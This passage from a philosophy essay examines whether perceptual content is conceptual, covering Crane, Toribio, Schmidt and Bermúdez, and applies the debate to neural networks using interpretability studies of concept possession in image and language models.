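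If so, the content of an experience includes more than the shape it represents, but the extra content may consist only of further properties. A square is symmetrical about the bisectors of its sides and about the bisectors of its angles, and these are different properties. A Russellian proposition can contain either one, whether the proposition is the content of a perception or a belief. The same applies to Peacocke's musical example, in which a listener hears middle C and the F sharp above it as either an augmented fourth or a diminished fifth. As he describes it, the upper note sounds like the seventh of a scale in one case and the fourth of a scale in the other, which are different relations to a keynote. To exclude the Russellian account, Peacocke would need two experiences that represent exactly the same properties but differ in how they present something.

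### The waterfall illusion

When a person watches a waterfall for a minute and then looks at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards, yet they also seem to stay where they are. Crane argued in 1988 that this experience has a contradictory content. The motion and the stillness both belong to how the rocks look, so the conflict is not between how they look and what the viewer knows about them.

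Crane combines this description with the principle that if someone can rationally judge that a thing is F and that it is not G, then F and G are different concepts. For example, someone can rationally judge that a glass contains water and that it does not contain H₂O, so *water* and *H₂O* are different concepts. But the viewer's experience represents the rocks as both moving and not moving, and there is only one concept of motion involved. Since the principle does not hold for the experience, Crane infers that the experience's content is not conceptual.

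Crane's argument does not depend on anyone lacking a concept. Everyone who undergoes the illusion may have the concept of motion, and his premise is about what the experience represents. His argument therefore seems to support the content view better than the arguments about shades, dogs and pyramids do.

One weakness of the argument is that Laurence and Margolis do not find the experience contradictory. To them, the object as a whole appears to stay still while some of its features seem to flow or stretch within its outline, so nothing appears both to move and not to move in the same respect. Another weakness is that such a dispute is hard to settle, because each side relies on its own description of what the illusion is like.

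The other weakness remains even if Crane has described the illusion correctly. His principle concerns what a person can *rationally judge*. Rational people avoid judging contradictions, but the visual system may produce conflicting signals that nothing reconciles. Perception and rational belief could therefore differ in which contents they allow without differing in the kind of content they have. If contents are sets of possible worlds, for example, a contradictory content is still a set of worlds, the empty one. A philosopher who defines concepts by the standards of rational judgement will disagree, because on her definition a content that isn't subject to those standards cannot consist of concepts. Her conclusion then depends on that definition, which the illusion only illustrates.

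### The missing step

Byrne, Speaks and Crowther object that arguments from missing concepts establish at most the state view. The inference from concept-independence to the content view fails if there is one coherent case in which perception is concept-independent and the content view is false. Suppose that all contents are sets of possible worlds, that anyone with normal sight can see red27, and that only people with a concept of red27 can believe that a chip has that shade. Perception is then concept-independent and belief is not, though both have the same kind of content.

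According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*, someone who holds the state view can even say that a perception has no content beyond that of the beliefs it would produce.

The same objection applies to arguments from how much people see. A person on a busy street sees the colours, shapes and positions of dozens of things, but her belief that the street is busy leaves out nearly all of this detail. Peacocke uses scenario content to describe it. Speaks replies that a very complicated Russellian proposition could describe it equally well, and nothing prevents perceptions from having very complicated contents.

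Schmidt notes that the critics' point also affects conceptualists. If the concepts a subject needs have no bearing on the kind of content her state has, McDowell cannot show that perceptual contents consist of concepts by showing that perceivers need concepts. But McDowell has a separate argument that starts from reasons. A person can treat her experience as a reason for a belief and ask whether it is a good reason. McDowell thinks she could not examine the relation between the experience and the belief unless both had conceptual content.

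Peacocke calls McDowell's inference a non sequitur. A thinker can ask herself, "Is something's looking that way a reason for judging that it's square?" She uses a demonstrative concept to refer to the way the thing looks, but the way it looks need not be a concept, just as a person can think about a tree without the tree being a concept. Heck also accepts that states with nonconceptual content can stand in rational relations to beliefs. So McDowell's argument does concern content, but its main premise is doubtful.

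Heck also has an argument that avoids the gap. Someone who sees two separate patches of the same blue can wonder whether they are the same shade. According to Schmidt, Heck thinks this could not happen if the person were using one concept twice, so the perception must represent the shade in some other way. The argument starts from a fact about how the shade appears to the person. Toribio and Schmidt rely on similar facts when they try to supply the missing step.

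### Toribio on how the subject grasps the world

Josefa Toribio answered the critics in *State versus Content* (2008). Her argument begins with a requirement that Bermúdez also accepts, and which de Sá Pereira calls Bermúdez's condition:

1. The content we ascribe to a state must capture how its subject grasps the world.
2. How a subject grasps the world depends on her cognitive capacities.
3. So a subject who lacks the relevant concepts cannot have a state with the corresponding conceptual content.

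If this is right, the state view entails the content view. When a perceiver sees red27 without having a concept of it, she grasps the shade in some other way, and the content of her perception must reflect that.

One could reply that the content of a subject's perception might be a Russellian proposition or a set of worlds, in which case it does not consist of concepts even when the subject has them. Toribio rejects both options. She argues that a content must explain how a rational person can believe something about Romeo and disbelieve it about Montague's son, as Tybalt does, and how someone can have a belief about a thing that does not exist. De Sá Pereira extends these requirements to perception. A person may see a vase both directly and in a mirror without realising they are the same vase, or may hallucinate a vase. Russellian propositions and sets of worlds seem too coarse for such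 cases, which leaves contents that include ways of presenting things. For a perceiver who lacks the concepts, these ways have to be nonconceptual.

Laurence and Margolis's criticism does not affect this argument, because Toribio claims only that the content view follows if the state view is true. Sanhueza Rodríguez attacks the entailment itself. Some philosophers think that perception is basically a relation of direct awareness between a person and the things around her, and that it has no representational content. They can accept that perception does not require concepts but deny that it has nonconceptual content. He also observes that Crowther only needed to show that the state claim and the content claim differ in meaning, and two claims can differ in meaning even if one entails the other.

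He is right that the entailment fails without the assumption that perceptions have content. But researchers who study a network's activations usually grant that assumption and want to know what kind of content perceptions have, and his reply offers them little. Their dispute with Toribio will be about whether content must capture how the subject grasps the world.

### Schmidt on justified inference

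Schmidt thinks that we can draw conclusions about content if conceptual states are those in which a subject *exercises* concepts. In *Yes, We Can* she defends what she calls the state-to-content principle, that a state has conceptual content if and only if it is a conceptual state in this sense. She argues for it by asking why philosophers ascribe contents to perceptions and beliefs. One reason is to explain how people's beliefs about the world can be justified.

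Schmidt begins with belief. When Dagmar infers that some animals are orange, whether her conclusion is justified depends on which concepts she uses and how she combines them. Mary Jane believes that her neighbour is Peter Parker and that Spider-Man is a superhero, but she does not know that Peter Parker is Spider-Man. If her beliefs were only about the man himself, regardless of how she thought of him, it seems she could justifiably conclude that her neighbour is a superhero. She can't, so the contents of her beliefs must be as fine-grained as her concepts. Schmidt therefore takes them to be Fregean.

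If perceivers do not have to exercise concepts, this reason for ascribing Fregean contents does not apply to perception. Schmidt recommends looking at phenomenology instead, which she thinks favours scenario content. She adds that scenarios help with justification. A perceiver has no visual justification for beliefs about an object hidden from her, so the object should not figure in the content of her experience.

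Schmidt's account of belief is persuasive, but her account of perception is weaker. Lacking one reason to accept Fregean content does not rule it out, nor is it a reason to choose scenarios over Russellian propositions. A Russellian can also leave out the hidden object. Schmidt chooses scenarios because of how she describes what perception is like, so her argument for the content view relies on a premise about phenomenology as well as one about concepts. She also concedes that scenarios make it harder to give a simple account of how perceptions justify beliefs, since a belief cannot just take over a content that is not a proposition.

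In the chapter, Schmidt acknowledges that her defence also relies on views about justification that most participants in the debate share. They tend to think that experience justifies beliefs immediately and that a person must at least be able to become aware of her reasons. Some philosophers think instead that a belief can be justified by something the believer has no access to, such as the reliability of her eyesight. They have less reason to insist that content should match how things strike her.

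### Grasp as a matter of form

Laura Duhau grants that a theory must explain how the subject grasps the world, but denies that the explanation must come from content. On her view, which draws on Fodor, the same content can occur in vehicles with different forms. Tybalt has two mental representations of one man. Since nothing in his mind links them, he can accept a sentence-like structure that contains one and reject a structure that contains the other. The two thoughts may have the same Russellian content, but their vehicles differ in syntax. Someone who mistakes a reflected vase for a second vase would likewise have two unlinked representations of the same vase.

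De Sá Pereira adds a comparison with David Kaplan's work on language. A man looks in a mirror and sees a person whose trousers are on fire, without realising that he is looking at himself. Once he realises this, he thinks "*my* trousers are on fire" and behaves very differently, although on Kaplan's account his thought has the same content as before. The difference lies in the role of the word "my", which refers to whoever uses it.

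De Sá Pereira does not accept Duhau's explanation, because people are not conscious of the syntax of their mental representations, whereas Tybalt's problem arises in what he consciously thinks. De Sá Pereira says that to explain how a rational person could fail to notice that she is seeing one object twice, we have to suppose that her experiences represent different identifying properties of it. Schmidt makes a related objection, that differences between vehicles cannot affect what a person is justified in believing unless they affect conscious experience, in which case the difference will appear in the content.

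Neither objection is conclusive. The form of a person's representations can explain what she fails to infer even if she is unaware of that form, just as her neurons can. Duhau still needs to say why Tybalt's failure is rational, but she can reply that he has no evidence that would lead him to link the two representations. De Sá Pereira's own explanation does not require Fregean content either, since a Russellian proposition can include the identifying properties.

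Schmidt's dilemma depends on the assumption that every difference in conscious experience is a difference in content. Settegast (2023) gives a reason to doubt this. On his reading of McDowell, perceptions and thoughts can have the same Fregean content but present it differently. Perception presents it through the sensory character of the experience, while thought presents it linguistically. If this position is coherent, perception and thought can differ in what they are like without differing in content.

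### One state, several contents

De Sá Pereira agrees with Toribio that Fregean content best explains cases like Tybalt's, but he thinks other cases call for coarser content. The grass of a London garden looks light green to him on a sunny day and dark green on a cloudy day, but he sees the same greenness both times and can go on to think about it. Two children who look at a toy from opposite sides of a room both see that toy, and can quarrel over it. If each perception represented only "the toy that causes this experience from here", it would be hard to explain how the children can disagree about the same thing.

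De Sá Pereira concludes from cases like these that each view is better for some purposes. He thinks Toribio and Bermúdez overlook this because they assume that each state has exactly one real content. On his alternative, *content pragmatism*, propositions are tools for classifying mental states, much as pounds are units for classifying people by weight.

The toy example gives the state view less support than he thinks. He assumes that the children's thoughts take their content from their perceptions, which a defender of the content view denies. She can say that both perceptions present the same toy in different ways and that both thoughts refer to it. Fregean contents determine what they are about, so the children can disagree about the same toy even if their thoughts present it differently.

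Schmidt's objection is more general. She accepts that an experience may have more than one content, but the content at issue in this debate has to capture how the world appears to the perceiver and also justify the perceiver's beliefs. Since a perceiver is normally aware of only one content, Schmidt thinks philosophers should not assign two to meet two theoretical needs. This is a fair demand on anyone describing a person's perspective, but it is less compelling for a psychologist who wants to predict what the person will do.

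### Systems without a settled point of view

The sides disagree about the premise that a state's content must capture how its subject grasps the world. Toribio and Schmidt rely on this premise. Stalnaker rejects it, at least if grasp includes how a person thinks of a thing. Duhau explains grasp by the form of the vehicle. De Sá Pereira accepts the premise but denies that a single content can satisfy it.

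The arguments from concepts to content all concern people, or at least animals, for whom there is some way the world seems. Nobody has established that there is a way things seem to a neural network. A language model might also give different answers to the same question under slightly different prompts, so that no single grasp of the facts would explain both answers. It is then unclear what the arguments' premise requires.

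Cognitive science already ascribes content to states that do not reflect how a subject understands anything. For example, psychologists say that a visual state represents a zero-crossing because this helps to explain how the visual system detects edges. The state contributes to a person's sight, but it works in isolation from her beliefs, and its content does not have to match how she thinks of anything. If a network's early visual states are similar, Toribio's argument does not apply to them, because there is no subject's understanding for their content to capture.

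A defender of the premise could restate it in functional terms, as the sensible rule that the content we ascribe to a system must reflect the distinctions the system itself uses. If a vision-language model treats the two red swatches alike in all later processing, we should not say that it represents the difference between them. But this rule only limits how much detail the content may have. It doesn't determine the kind of content, since Russellian propositions and scenarios can both include the exact hues.

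Cases of failed recognition give the same result. Suppose the model receives a photograph of a mug beside a mirror and reports two mugs. Duhau's explanation would be that the model has a separate vehicle for each image of the mug and nothing has linked them. An explanation by content would be that the model's states present one mug in two ways. De Sá Pereira preferred an explanation by content because the failure occurs in conscious thought, and Schmidt's dilemma about vehicles also depended on conscious experience. If there is no evidence that the model is conscious, neither consideration counts against Duhau's explanation. His explanation also has a practical advantage, because researchers can look for the two vehicles and try linking them.

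That does not make the state view true of networks, because a researcher would still have to show that the model's belief-like states require concepts and that its perception-like states do not. It also does not make the content view false, because someone could argue for that view without mentioning the subject's grasp of concepts. Toribio argues in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism* that the structure of a representation helps determine what kind of content it has. If so, some arguments from a state's structure are relevant to its content, and such an argument could apply to a system whether or not it has a point of view.

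## What makes a mental state depend on concepts

Someone sees that a cup is yellow and comes to believe it. According to the state view, the belief requires the concept *yellow* and the perception does not, although both may have the same kind of content. In 2007 José Luis Bermúdez asked defenders of this view to explain the difference. They cannot explain it by saying that the contents of beliefs consist of concepts, because perceptions with the same kind of content would then require concepts too. Bermúdez thinks that the two remaining candidates, functional role and phenomenology, also fail to explain the difference.

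### Who has to answer

The content view itself explains why some mental states depend on concepts. If the content of a belief consists of concepts, nobody can have the belief without having those concepts. If perceptual content is of another kind, it doesn't follow that perception requires concepts.

The neutral state view makes no claim about kinds of content, so its defenders can use this explanation too. Bermúdez's demand is a problem only for someone who also claims that perception and belief have the same kind of content.

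Sanhueza Rodríguez suggests that the content view must also explain why beliefs have contents that consist of concepts when perceptions do not. He does not develop the point, but Heck's account of content shows why it matters. People who believe that *a* is F and that all Fs are G tend to believe that *a* is G, at least when the question comes up. Heck gives beliefs structured contents because this makes such patterns easy to state and is a step towards explaining them. So one of the best arguments that beliefs have a special kind of content starts from the role beliefs play in reasoning.

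A defender of the content view can reply that belief requires concepts because of its content, and that its role is only evidence for that content. That may be right, but it needs an argument. It also doesn't help anyone who agrees with Stalnaker that all contents are sets of possible worlds. On his account, all mental states have the same kind of content, so if belief still requires concepts, something other than the kind of content must explain why.

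### The answer from functional role

Sanhueza Rodríguez bases his answer on the philosopher David Armstrong's remark that an organism can take account of its surroundings only if they affect it, and affect it differently when they differ. Armstrong identifies perceptions with these effects, so which perception someone has depends largely on what is affecting her senses. Beliefs are not tied to present surroundings in this way, so something else must determine which belief a person has. Sanhueza Rodríguez thinks it reasonable to suppose that the person's concepts do.

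Sanhueza Rodríguez admits that his account is only a sketch. It gives a good reason why perceptions need not involve concepts, since the perceiver's surroundings can play the role that concepts would otherwise play. His case that other mental states must involve concepts is weaker. Even if something has to take the place of present surroundings in those states, he does not show that it has to be a concept rather than a stored image or a habit.

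The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more general objection. A defender of the state view might say that the role of belief depends on conceptual capacities, while the role of perception does not. The defender must then explain why only the first role depends on them, which is the original question again. De Sá Pereira finds the same objection in Bermúdez.

The objection applies to some appeals to role but not all. If an applicant asks why a job requires a driving licence, it helps to hear that the job is delivering parcels by van, but not that only licence-holders can do the job. Similarly, we could explain why belief requires concepts by describing what belief's role involves and why concepts are necessary for it.

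Distinguishing mental states by role also has a precedent. A belief and a desire can share a content, and Laurence and Margolis note that intentions and beliefs have the same type of content too. But this precedent only partly supports the state view. An intention to water the plants and a belief that one will water them both require the concepts of watering and of plants, so the example does not show that a difference in role can make one state require concepts when another does not.

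### Describing the role without the word "concept"

A driver believes that her left front tyre needs air. She uses this belief to decide whether to take the motorway, to explain to a passenger why the car is pulling to one side, and to plan her stop for petrol. If a pressure gauge gives a normal reading, she drops the belief. She can also think that the right front tyre needs air, that the left front tyre is new, or that if a tyre needs air the garage will be busy. We can describe how she uses her belief across tasks, revises it in response to evidence and recombines it with other thoughts without mentioning concepts.

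Use across tasks and revision by evidence do not explain much about what makes a mental state depend on concepts. Heck discusses cognitive maps, the mental maps that people and animals use to find their way around. A person's map of Boston lasts when she shuts her eyes, and she uses it to walk to work, imagine a route and form beliefs about where things are. She also revises it in response to evidence. If it places a café on a corner where she finds a bank, she moves or removes the café's marker and adds one for the bank. Yet Heck argues that having such a map is quite different from having a set of beliefs. Someone can know how to get to a place and have no idea how to give directions. No map is the negation of her map of Boston, and no map represents that either her map or her wife's is correct.

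The map therefore plays much of the role of a belief, and that role doesn't seem to require concepts of streets or corners. Similarly, a belief-like state in a network might not depend on concepts.

Recombination is more promising. Evans held that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. He called this the Generality Constraint. It suggests an explanation of why belief requires concepts:

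1. To believe that *a* is F, a subject must be able to use the belief in reasoning with an open-ended range of other thoughts about *a* and about things that are F.
2. She can do this because she has a separate ability to think of a thing as F, which she also uses in those other thoughts.
3. To have the concept F is to have that ability.
4. So to believe that *a* is F, she must have the concept F.

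The word "concept" first appears in line 3, after the earlier lines have described the role and identified the ability behind it. Seeing that a cup is yellow doesn't require a similar ability. The visual system has to register the colour and make it available, perhaps for reaching towards the right cup. It could do this in a creature that couldn't think about yellow things in general.

One difficulty is that perception recombines things too. Anyone who can see a yellow cup beside a blue plate can presumably see a blue cup beside a yellow plate. Laurence and Margolis report that Mohan Matthen, a philosopher of perception, finds combinatorial structure in visual sensations and thinks this structure makes them suited to expressing propositions. So the difference must lie in how far the recombination goes. We can easily think that if the cup is yellow then it belongs to Anna, or that every cup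 in Portugal is yellow, but we can't see either of these things. Heck mentions Jacob Beck's suggestion that even conceptual thought may not allow unrestricted recombination. If so, concept-dependence may be a matter of degree, and a defender of the state view will have to say how much recombination is enough.

### Explanation or correlation

Line 2 of the argument explains a pattern that could have another cause. Heck distinguishes a weak form of the Generality Constraint from a strong one. The weak form requires only the pattern, which is that a creature that can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. The strong form requires that the creature's ability to think that *a* is F be made up of an ability to think of *a* and an ability to think of a thing as F.

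A creature might satisfy the weak form but not the strong one if it had a separate, unconnected ability for each thought and these abilities happened to fit the pattern. The role of its beliefs would then accompany recombination without depending on any reusable ability. Heck finds such a creature empirically implausible. When it learned to think that *a* is G, it would also have to gain the abilities to think that *b* is G and that *c* is G, and it would be a mystery why it gained them together.

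Cahen (2010), in *Perception and Nonconceptual Apprehension*, reaches a similar conclusion about inference. Having a belief disposes a person to draw some conclusions and not others. But being hit repeatedly on the head with a mallet might also dispose someone to move from one thought to another, and even if the step were a good one, she would not be taking it for a reason. Cahen concludes that a list of dispositions only describes what needs explaining, and that the explanation must include the capacities a person uses in having the belief.

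He also argues against defining belief's role by a list of particular conclusions. In Sophocles' play, Oedipus marries Jocasta without knowing that she is his mother, while the prophet Tiresias knows. Both men can believe that Jocasta is beautiful, using the same concepts, but they will draw very different conclusions from it. Their beliefs are alike in that each man can combine this belief with whatever else he believes.

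Recombination therefore explains concept-dependence when a reusable ability produces the recombination, and otherwise only correlates with it. This makes the functional-role answer partly empirical. It also means that a functional role, in the sense needed here, has to include something about how a subject's abilities are organised, as well as inputs and outputs.

The answer is also weaker than the definition of concept-dependence, which says that *no possible* subject can have the belief without the concepts. Evans's followers treat the Generality Constraint as a necessary truth about thinking. But according to Toribio, Fodor considers it very unlikely, though perhaps not impossible, that a creature could think that Mary is intelligent and John is tall without being able to think that Mary is tall and John is intelligent. If Fodor is right, line 1 is a psychological law, and a creature very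 different from us could be an exception to it. The argument would then explain why the beliefs of creatures like us require concepts, which is informative but less than the state view claims.

Line 3 depends on what a concept is, and philosophers disagree about that. If being able to have thoughts that involve a concept is enough for possessing it, then belief trivially requires concepts, and half of Bermúdez's question disappears. On a more generous account, perception requires concepts too. Carvalho, in a 2021 reply to Sanhueza Rodríguez, gives the example of Alva Noë, who counts some sensorimotor skills as simple concepts. By this standard, a person has a simple concept of displacement if she can move her eyes, head and body to keep a moving object in the middle of her visual field. Noë thinks that perceiving consists in using such skills, which blurs the contrast between perception and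 belief. Carvalho rightly concludes that a defender of the state view cannot put off saying what concepts are.

The last risk of this answer is that a successful defence of the state view could lead to the content view. Heck thinks that the kind of content we ascribe to a state should reflect the structure that explains what the state does. He concludes that if beliefs satisfy the strong form of the Generality Constraint and perceptions do not, their contents differ in kind. But the structure might belong to the vehicle alone. On Fodor's account, as Cahen describes it, concepts are parts of mental representations and not of their contents, so a perception could have the same kind of content as a belief without having a vehicle built from concepts. The state view can therefore meet Bermúdez's demand without a difference in content, unless a further argument shows that the structure of a vehicle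 affects the kind of content it has.

### The answer from phenomenology

Seeing a yellow cup is a vivid experience, while believing that there is one in the next room is not. A defender of the state view might instead use this difference to explain why belief requires concepts and perception does not. Bermúdez objects that it is unclear why having or lacking a feel should determine whether a state requires concepts.

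A good way to test the proposal is to vary how a state feels and see whether the need for concepts changes. The driver may have believed for a week that her tyre needs air, mostly without thinking about it. When she sees the garage, the belief comes to mind. If conscious thought has a phenomenology, her belief has now acquired one, but she needed the concept *tyre* before and still needs it. Laurence and Margolis even take the conscious thoughts of ordinary adults as the clearest cases of states that involve concepts.

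Someone could reply that thinking has no feel of its own, and that the driver is only aware of inner speech or a mental picture of the tyre. Philosophers disagree about this. If the reply is correct, her conscious thought is not a counterexample, but the reply doesn't explain why a state without a feel would need concepts.

Unconscious perception is a harder case for the proposal. Early visual states, such as those that represent zero-crossings, involve no experience, yet people do not need the corresponding concepts to be in them. Evans's account is even less favourable, and close to the opposite of what the proposal requires, because it treats perceptual information as nonconceptual while it has no phenomenology and as conscious only once it reaches a system that applies concepts.

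Cahen describes a sergeant leading his platoon through the streets of Mosul. The sergeant suddenly feels uneasy and orders a halt, and moments later a bomb goes off in a nearby car. He cannot say what alarmed him, but his decisions of this kind are right much more often than chance would predict. He may have consciously seen something he could not put into words. But suppose his visual system picked up a cue that never became conscious. His lack of awareness would be an odd reason to infer that he needed a concept of the cue.

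A better version of the proposal appeals to the specificity of experience. Heck observes that a blue thing always looks some completely specific shade of blue, and it is hard to imagine how a person's concepts could affect this. Specificity does seem to be connected to concept-independence, since concepts like *blue* group shades together and experience does not. But this connection doesn't depend on consciousness, because an unconscious colour detector could register equally specific shades and would need colour concepts no more than a conscious perceiver does.

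Phenomenology may still help us decide what the content of an experience is like, as it does for Schmidt in *Yes, We Can*, but that does not explain why someone can have the experience without the relevant concepts.

A defender could also restrict the question to conscious states and set early vision aside. This is reasonable, since most of the recent debate is about conscious experience. But consciousness would then determine only which states the question covers, and we would still need to explain why some of those states require concepts.

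Heck, for example, uses "conscious" to refer to what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness, rather than to phenomenology. A perception is access conscious if it can serve as a reason for belief, which is a fact about what the perception can do. Anyone who explains concept-dependence by access consciousness is therefore explaining it by functional role again.

### Roles in networks

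Researchers can investigate the roles of a network's states by experiment. Millière and Buckner give the example of a language model continuing "The keys to the cabinet", where it should choose "are" over "is" although the nearest noun is singular. A probe may show that the model's activations carry information about grammatical number, but the model might not use it. Lasri and colleagues (2022) therefore erased this information from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. This is good evidence that the information helped produce agreement.

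A state can have a role without requiring any reusable ability, so having a role is not yet evidence about concept-dependence. To test for a reusable ability, researchers could look for a component that a vision-language model uses whenever it treats something as red, and then disable it. The model might use this component to sort pictures, to answer questions about tomatoes, and to draw conclusions from the sentence "all the red boxes are empty". If the functional-role answer applies to this model, disabling the component should remove its belief-like states about red things all at once, while its early visual states should still distinguish red patches from green ones.

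The intervention would have to leave the visual information in place. If the researchers erased every trace of redness from the activations, they would also destroy the perception-like state, so they could not learn whether that state needs the concept.

Such an experiment would also help show whether a network is the kind of creature that Heck finds implausible, one that learns each combination separately. A network is a more realistic candidate than an animal, because a model trained on enormous amounts of text could learn very many combinations this way. Millière and Buckner note that small changes in the wording of a task can make a model's performance collapse, which sceptics take as a sign that it relies on familiarity. If the model has a separate routine for each combination, damaging one should leave most of the others working, whereas damage to a common ability should make them all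 fail together. Real models may well fall between these cases.

The results would still need careful interpretation, because a state can depend on a concept in more than one way. Carvalho distinguishes causal, informational and constitutive dependence. When the dependence is only causal, learning a concept may enable someone to learn to tell things apart, but the concept is not part of her later experiences and supplies no information to them. For example, a birdwatcher might learn to see a faint stripe on a wing because a teacher explained what a wing bar is, and might still see such stripes after forgetting the explanation.

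During training, captions with colour words might teach an image encoder to separate two hues that it would otherwise have merged. Its states would then depend causally on the model having learned those words. But the encoder might still produce the same states after researchers disabled everything else the model had learned to do with the words. Disabling a component of a trained model tests whether the model's current states depend on that component. To test whether the concept was needed for the states to develop, researchers would have to compare models trained differently.

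Only the present kind of dependence bears directly on whether the model exercises a concept in a given state. A defender of the state view who talks only of *possessing* concepts should say which kind of dependence she means. Otherwise, the same results may seem both to support and to refute her view.

### If phenomenology is what matters

Whether any network has phenomenology is disputed, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Interpretability tools reveal a network's activations, their causes and their effects. Two researchers can accept the same measurements and agree about what will happen when they alter any activation, yet disagree about whether there is something it is like for a model to process a picture of a red patch. The tools will not settle their disagreement unless they also share a theory of which kinds of processing give rise to experience.

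If phenomenology is what makes perception concept-independent, researchers cannot use interpretability alone to identify which of a network's states are concept-independent, even with a complete description of those states' roles. They would also need a theory of experience. Interpretability tools could then help by showing whether the network does the kind of processing that the theory requires.

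If networks turned out to have no phenomenology, an edge detector in an early layer would lack the feature that, on this proposal, frees a state from needing concepts. Either the network would need a concept of an edge to be in that state, or the distinction between concept-dependent and concept-independent states would not apply to the network at all. The first option is very hard to believe of a few units responding to changes in brightness. If the distinction rests on functional role instead, researchers can apply it without first deciding whether the network is conscious.

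## What it takes for a neural network to possess a concept

Even researchers who classify a network's states by functional role need to know which concepts the network has. The state view contrasts perception with belief on this point, so whether the view is true of a given network can depend on how strict the test of concept possession is. Defenders of the content view also need a test, at least when they hold that the contents of beliefs consist of concepts.

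### Four tests

In an experiment published in 1987, the psychologist Renée Baillargeon let infants watch a screen swing through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. She then placed an object behind the screen. When the screen seemed to pass through the object, the infants became interested again, which suggests they had expected the hidden object to stop it.

Whether these infants have the concept of an object depends on the test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions several. If having a concept only means telling its instances from other things and acting on them suitably, the infants probably have it. They may also pass a test of re-identification, since they seem to keep track of the object while it is out of sight.

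Another test for possessing a concept is whether the thinker can use it in inference. Elizabeth Spelke credits infants with a primitive form of physical reasoning, so she thinks they can. McDowell sets a much higher standard by tying concepts to the ability to justify one's judgements, which he thinks requires language. His critics reply that the judgements may only need to be justified, even if the thinker can't defend them.

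Evans's Generality Constraint is also demanding, because it requires separable capacities that a thinker can reuse in other thoughts. Many psychologists believe that infants' expectations about moving objects come from a specialised system that is not integrated with the rest of their thinking. If so, the infants do not meet the constraint, because they cannot use the same capacities to think about other subjects.

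### Telling things apart

If discrimination is enough for possessing a concept, nearly every state of a network is conceptual. An edge detector responds differently to edges and to smooth regions, and later layers use the difference, so any network that represents edges would have the concept of an edge. Perception would then depend on concepts just as belief does, leaving no contrast between the two for the state view to explain.

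In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) went beyond discrimination and wrote four tests based on Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. They made pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They tested five image networks, three of which other researchers had already trained on large collections of pictures.

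One of Lovering and Pavlick's tests was close to plain discrimination. The networks named about 98% of new pictures correctly, even when two pictures differed only in the feature that separated two classes. Lovering and Pavlick then made colour a misleading cue by giving 99% of the training pictures in each class the same colour. When colour no longer matched class, the three pretrained networks still named about 75% of pictures correctly, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

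People did worse than the networks. In a study with 150 participants who saw three examples of each class, the majority answer was correct only 63% of the time, partly because clean and fuzzy edges were hard to distinguish. This doesn't mean that the participants lacked the concept of a fuzzy edge. As Lovering and Pavlick note, someone can mistake a cat for a skunk and still have the concept *cat*. So discrimination is a poor test of whether something has a concept, since an edge detector passes it too easily and a person who has the concept can do badly at it.

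### Recognising the same thing again

For people, re-identification is hard because memory is coarser than perception. A trained network doesn't have this difficulty in the same form, because its weights stay fixed and the same image normally produces the same activations a year later. If both samples occur in one conversation, a language model can use attention to consult the earlier one directly instead of remembering it. A useful test of re-identification therefore has to vary how the thing appears.

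In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B, a language model from Meta, descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. The model was right about 80% of the time after one example of the task and 89% after 24. When one example paired a description with a meaningless label, the model repeated the label at first, but it moved towards the correct word as the researchers added correct examples for *other* concepts, so it was not simply looking up descriptions it had just seen.

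Xu and colleagues also measured how similar the model's representations of different concepts were to one another, and compared these similarities across contexts. The similarities after one example correlated at 0.80 with those after 120 examples, and by 24 examples the correlation had risen to 0.97. *Moon*, for instance, would keep roughly the same neighbours whichever examples came first. This is good evidence that the model's representations share something stable across contexts, but it does not show that the model can combine *moon* freely with other concepts.

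Lovering and Pavlick also tested whether the networks had a reusable representation of a single feature. They trained a probe to detect a feature, such as a vertical layout, using only some classes, then applied it to classes that weren't in its training data. Even when the probe was trained on only one class per feature, its accuracy was around 75%, and it improved with more variety. The networks therefore represented "vertical" in a similar way whether the shapes were ovals or rectangles.

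Beckmann and Queloz (2025) set a stricter standard in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They compare concepts to what interpretability researchers call features, usually directions in the space of a network's activations. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and responded most strongly only when the bridge was present. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model named the bridge as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is sensitive to the bridge, specific to it and causally effective.

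One account takes a feature that unifies very different appearances of one thing as evidence of "conceptual understanding", the lowest of its three levels of understanding. This unification makes the comparison with concepts reasonable. But an edge detector could also be sensitive, specific and causally effective, so anyone who used only these three criteria would have to count many early perceptual states as conceptual.

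### Using a concept in inference

Lovering and Pavlick also tested whether the networks used the information that the probes had found. They removed the information about one feature, such as layout, and checked whether the network's classifications changed. A network that relied on its representation of layout should no longer have been able to tell a horizontal class from a vertical one. All five networks failed the test, because their accuracy on the removed feature stayed far above chance.

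Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks had separate representations of whole classes, such as "dax", and used those instead. But the failure may also be due to the method, which removed only the most prominent direction that carried the information. Removing more directions damaged the other features as well. The result gives reason to doubt that the networks used the concepts found by the probes, but it does not prove that they used no such concepts.

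A representation can also affect behaviour without taking part in inference. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents from computations that follow a general procedure. Millière and Buckner illustrate the first kind with a model that has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". An example of the second kind is inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", which works the same way whatever P and Q are about. A model that had only associations of the first kind could use the word "cat" fluently without being able to reason about cats.

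According to Millière and Buckner, G. Kim and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a general circuit for solving syllogisms in language models, but other parts of the model could override it when the conclusion conflicted with what the model had learned about the world. People are also more inclined to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, so it would be too strict to deny a network a concept because content sometimes interferes with its reasoning.

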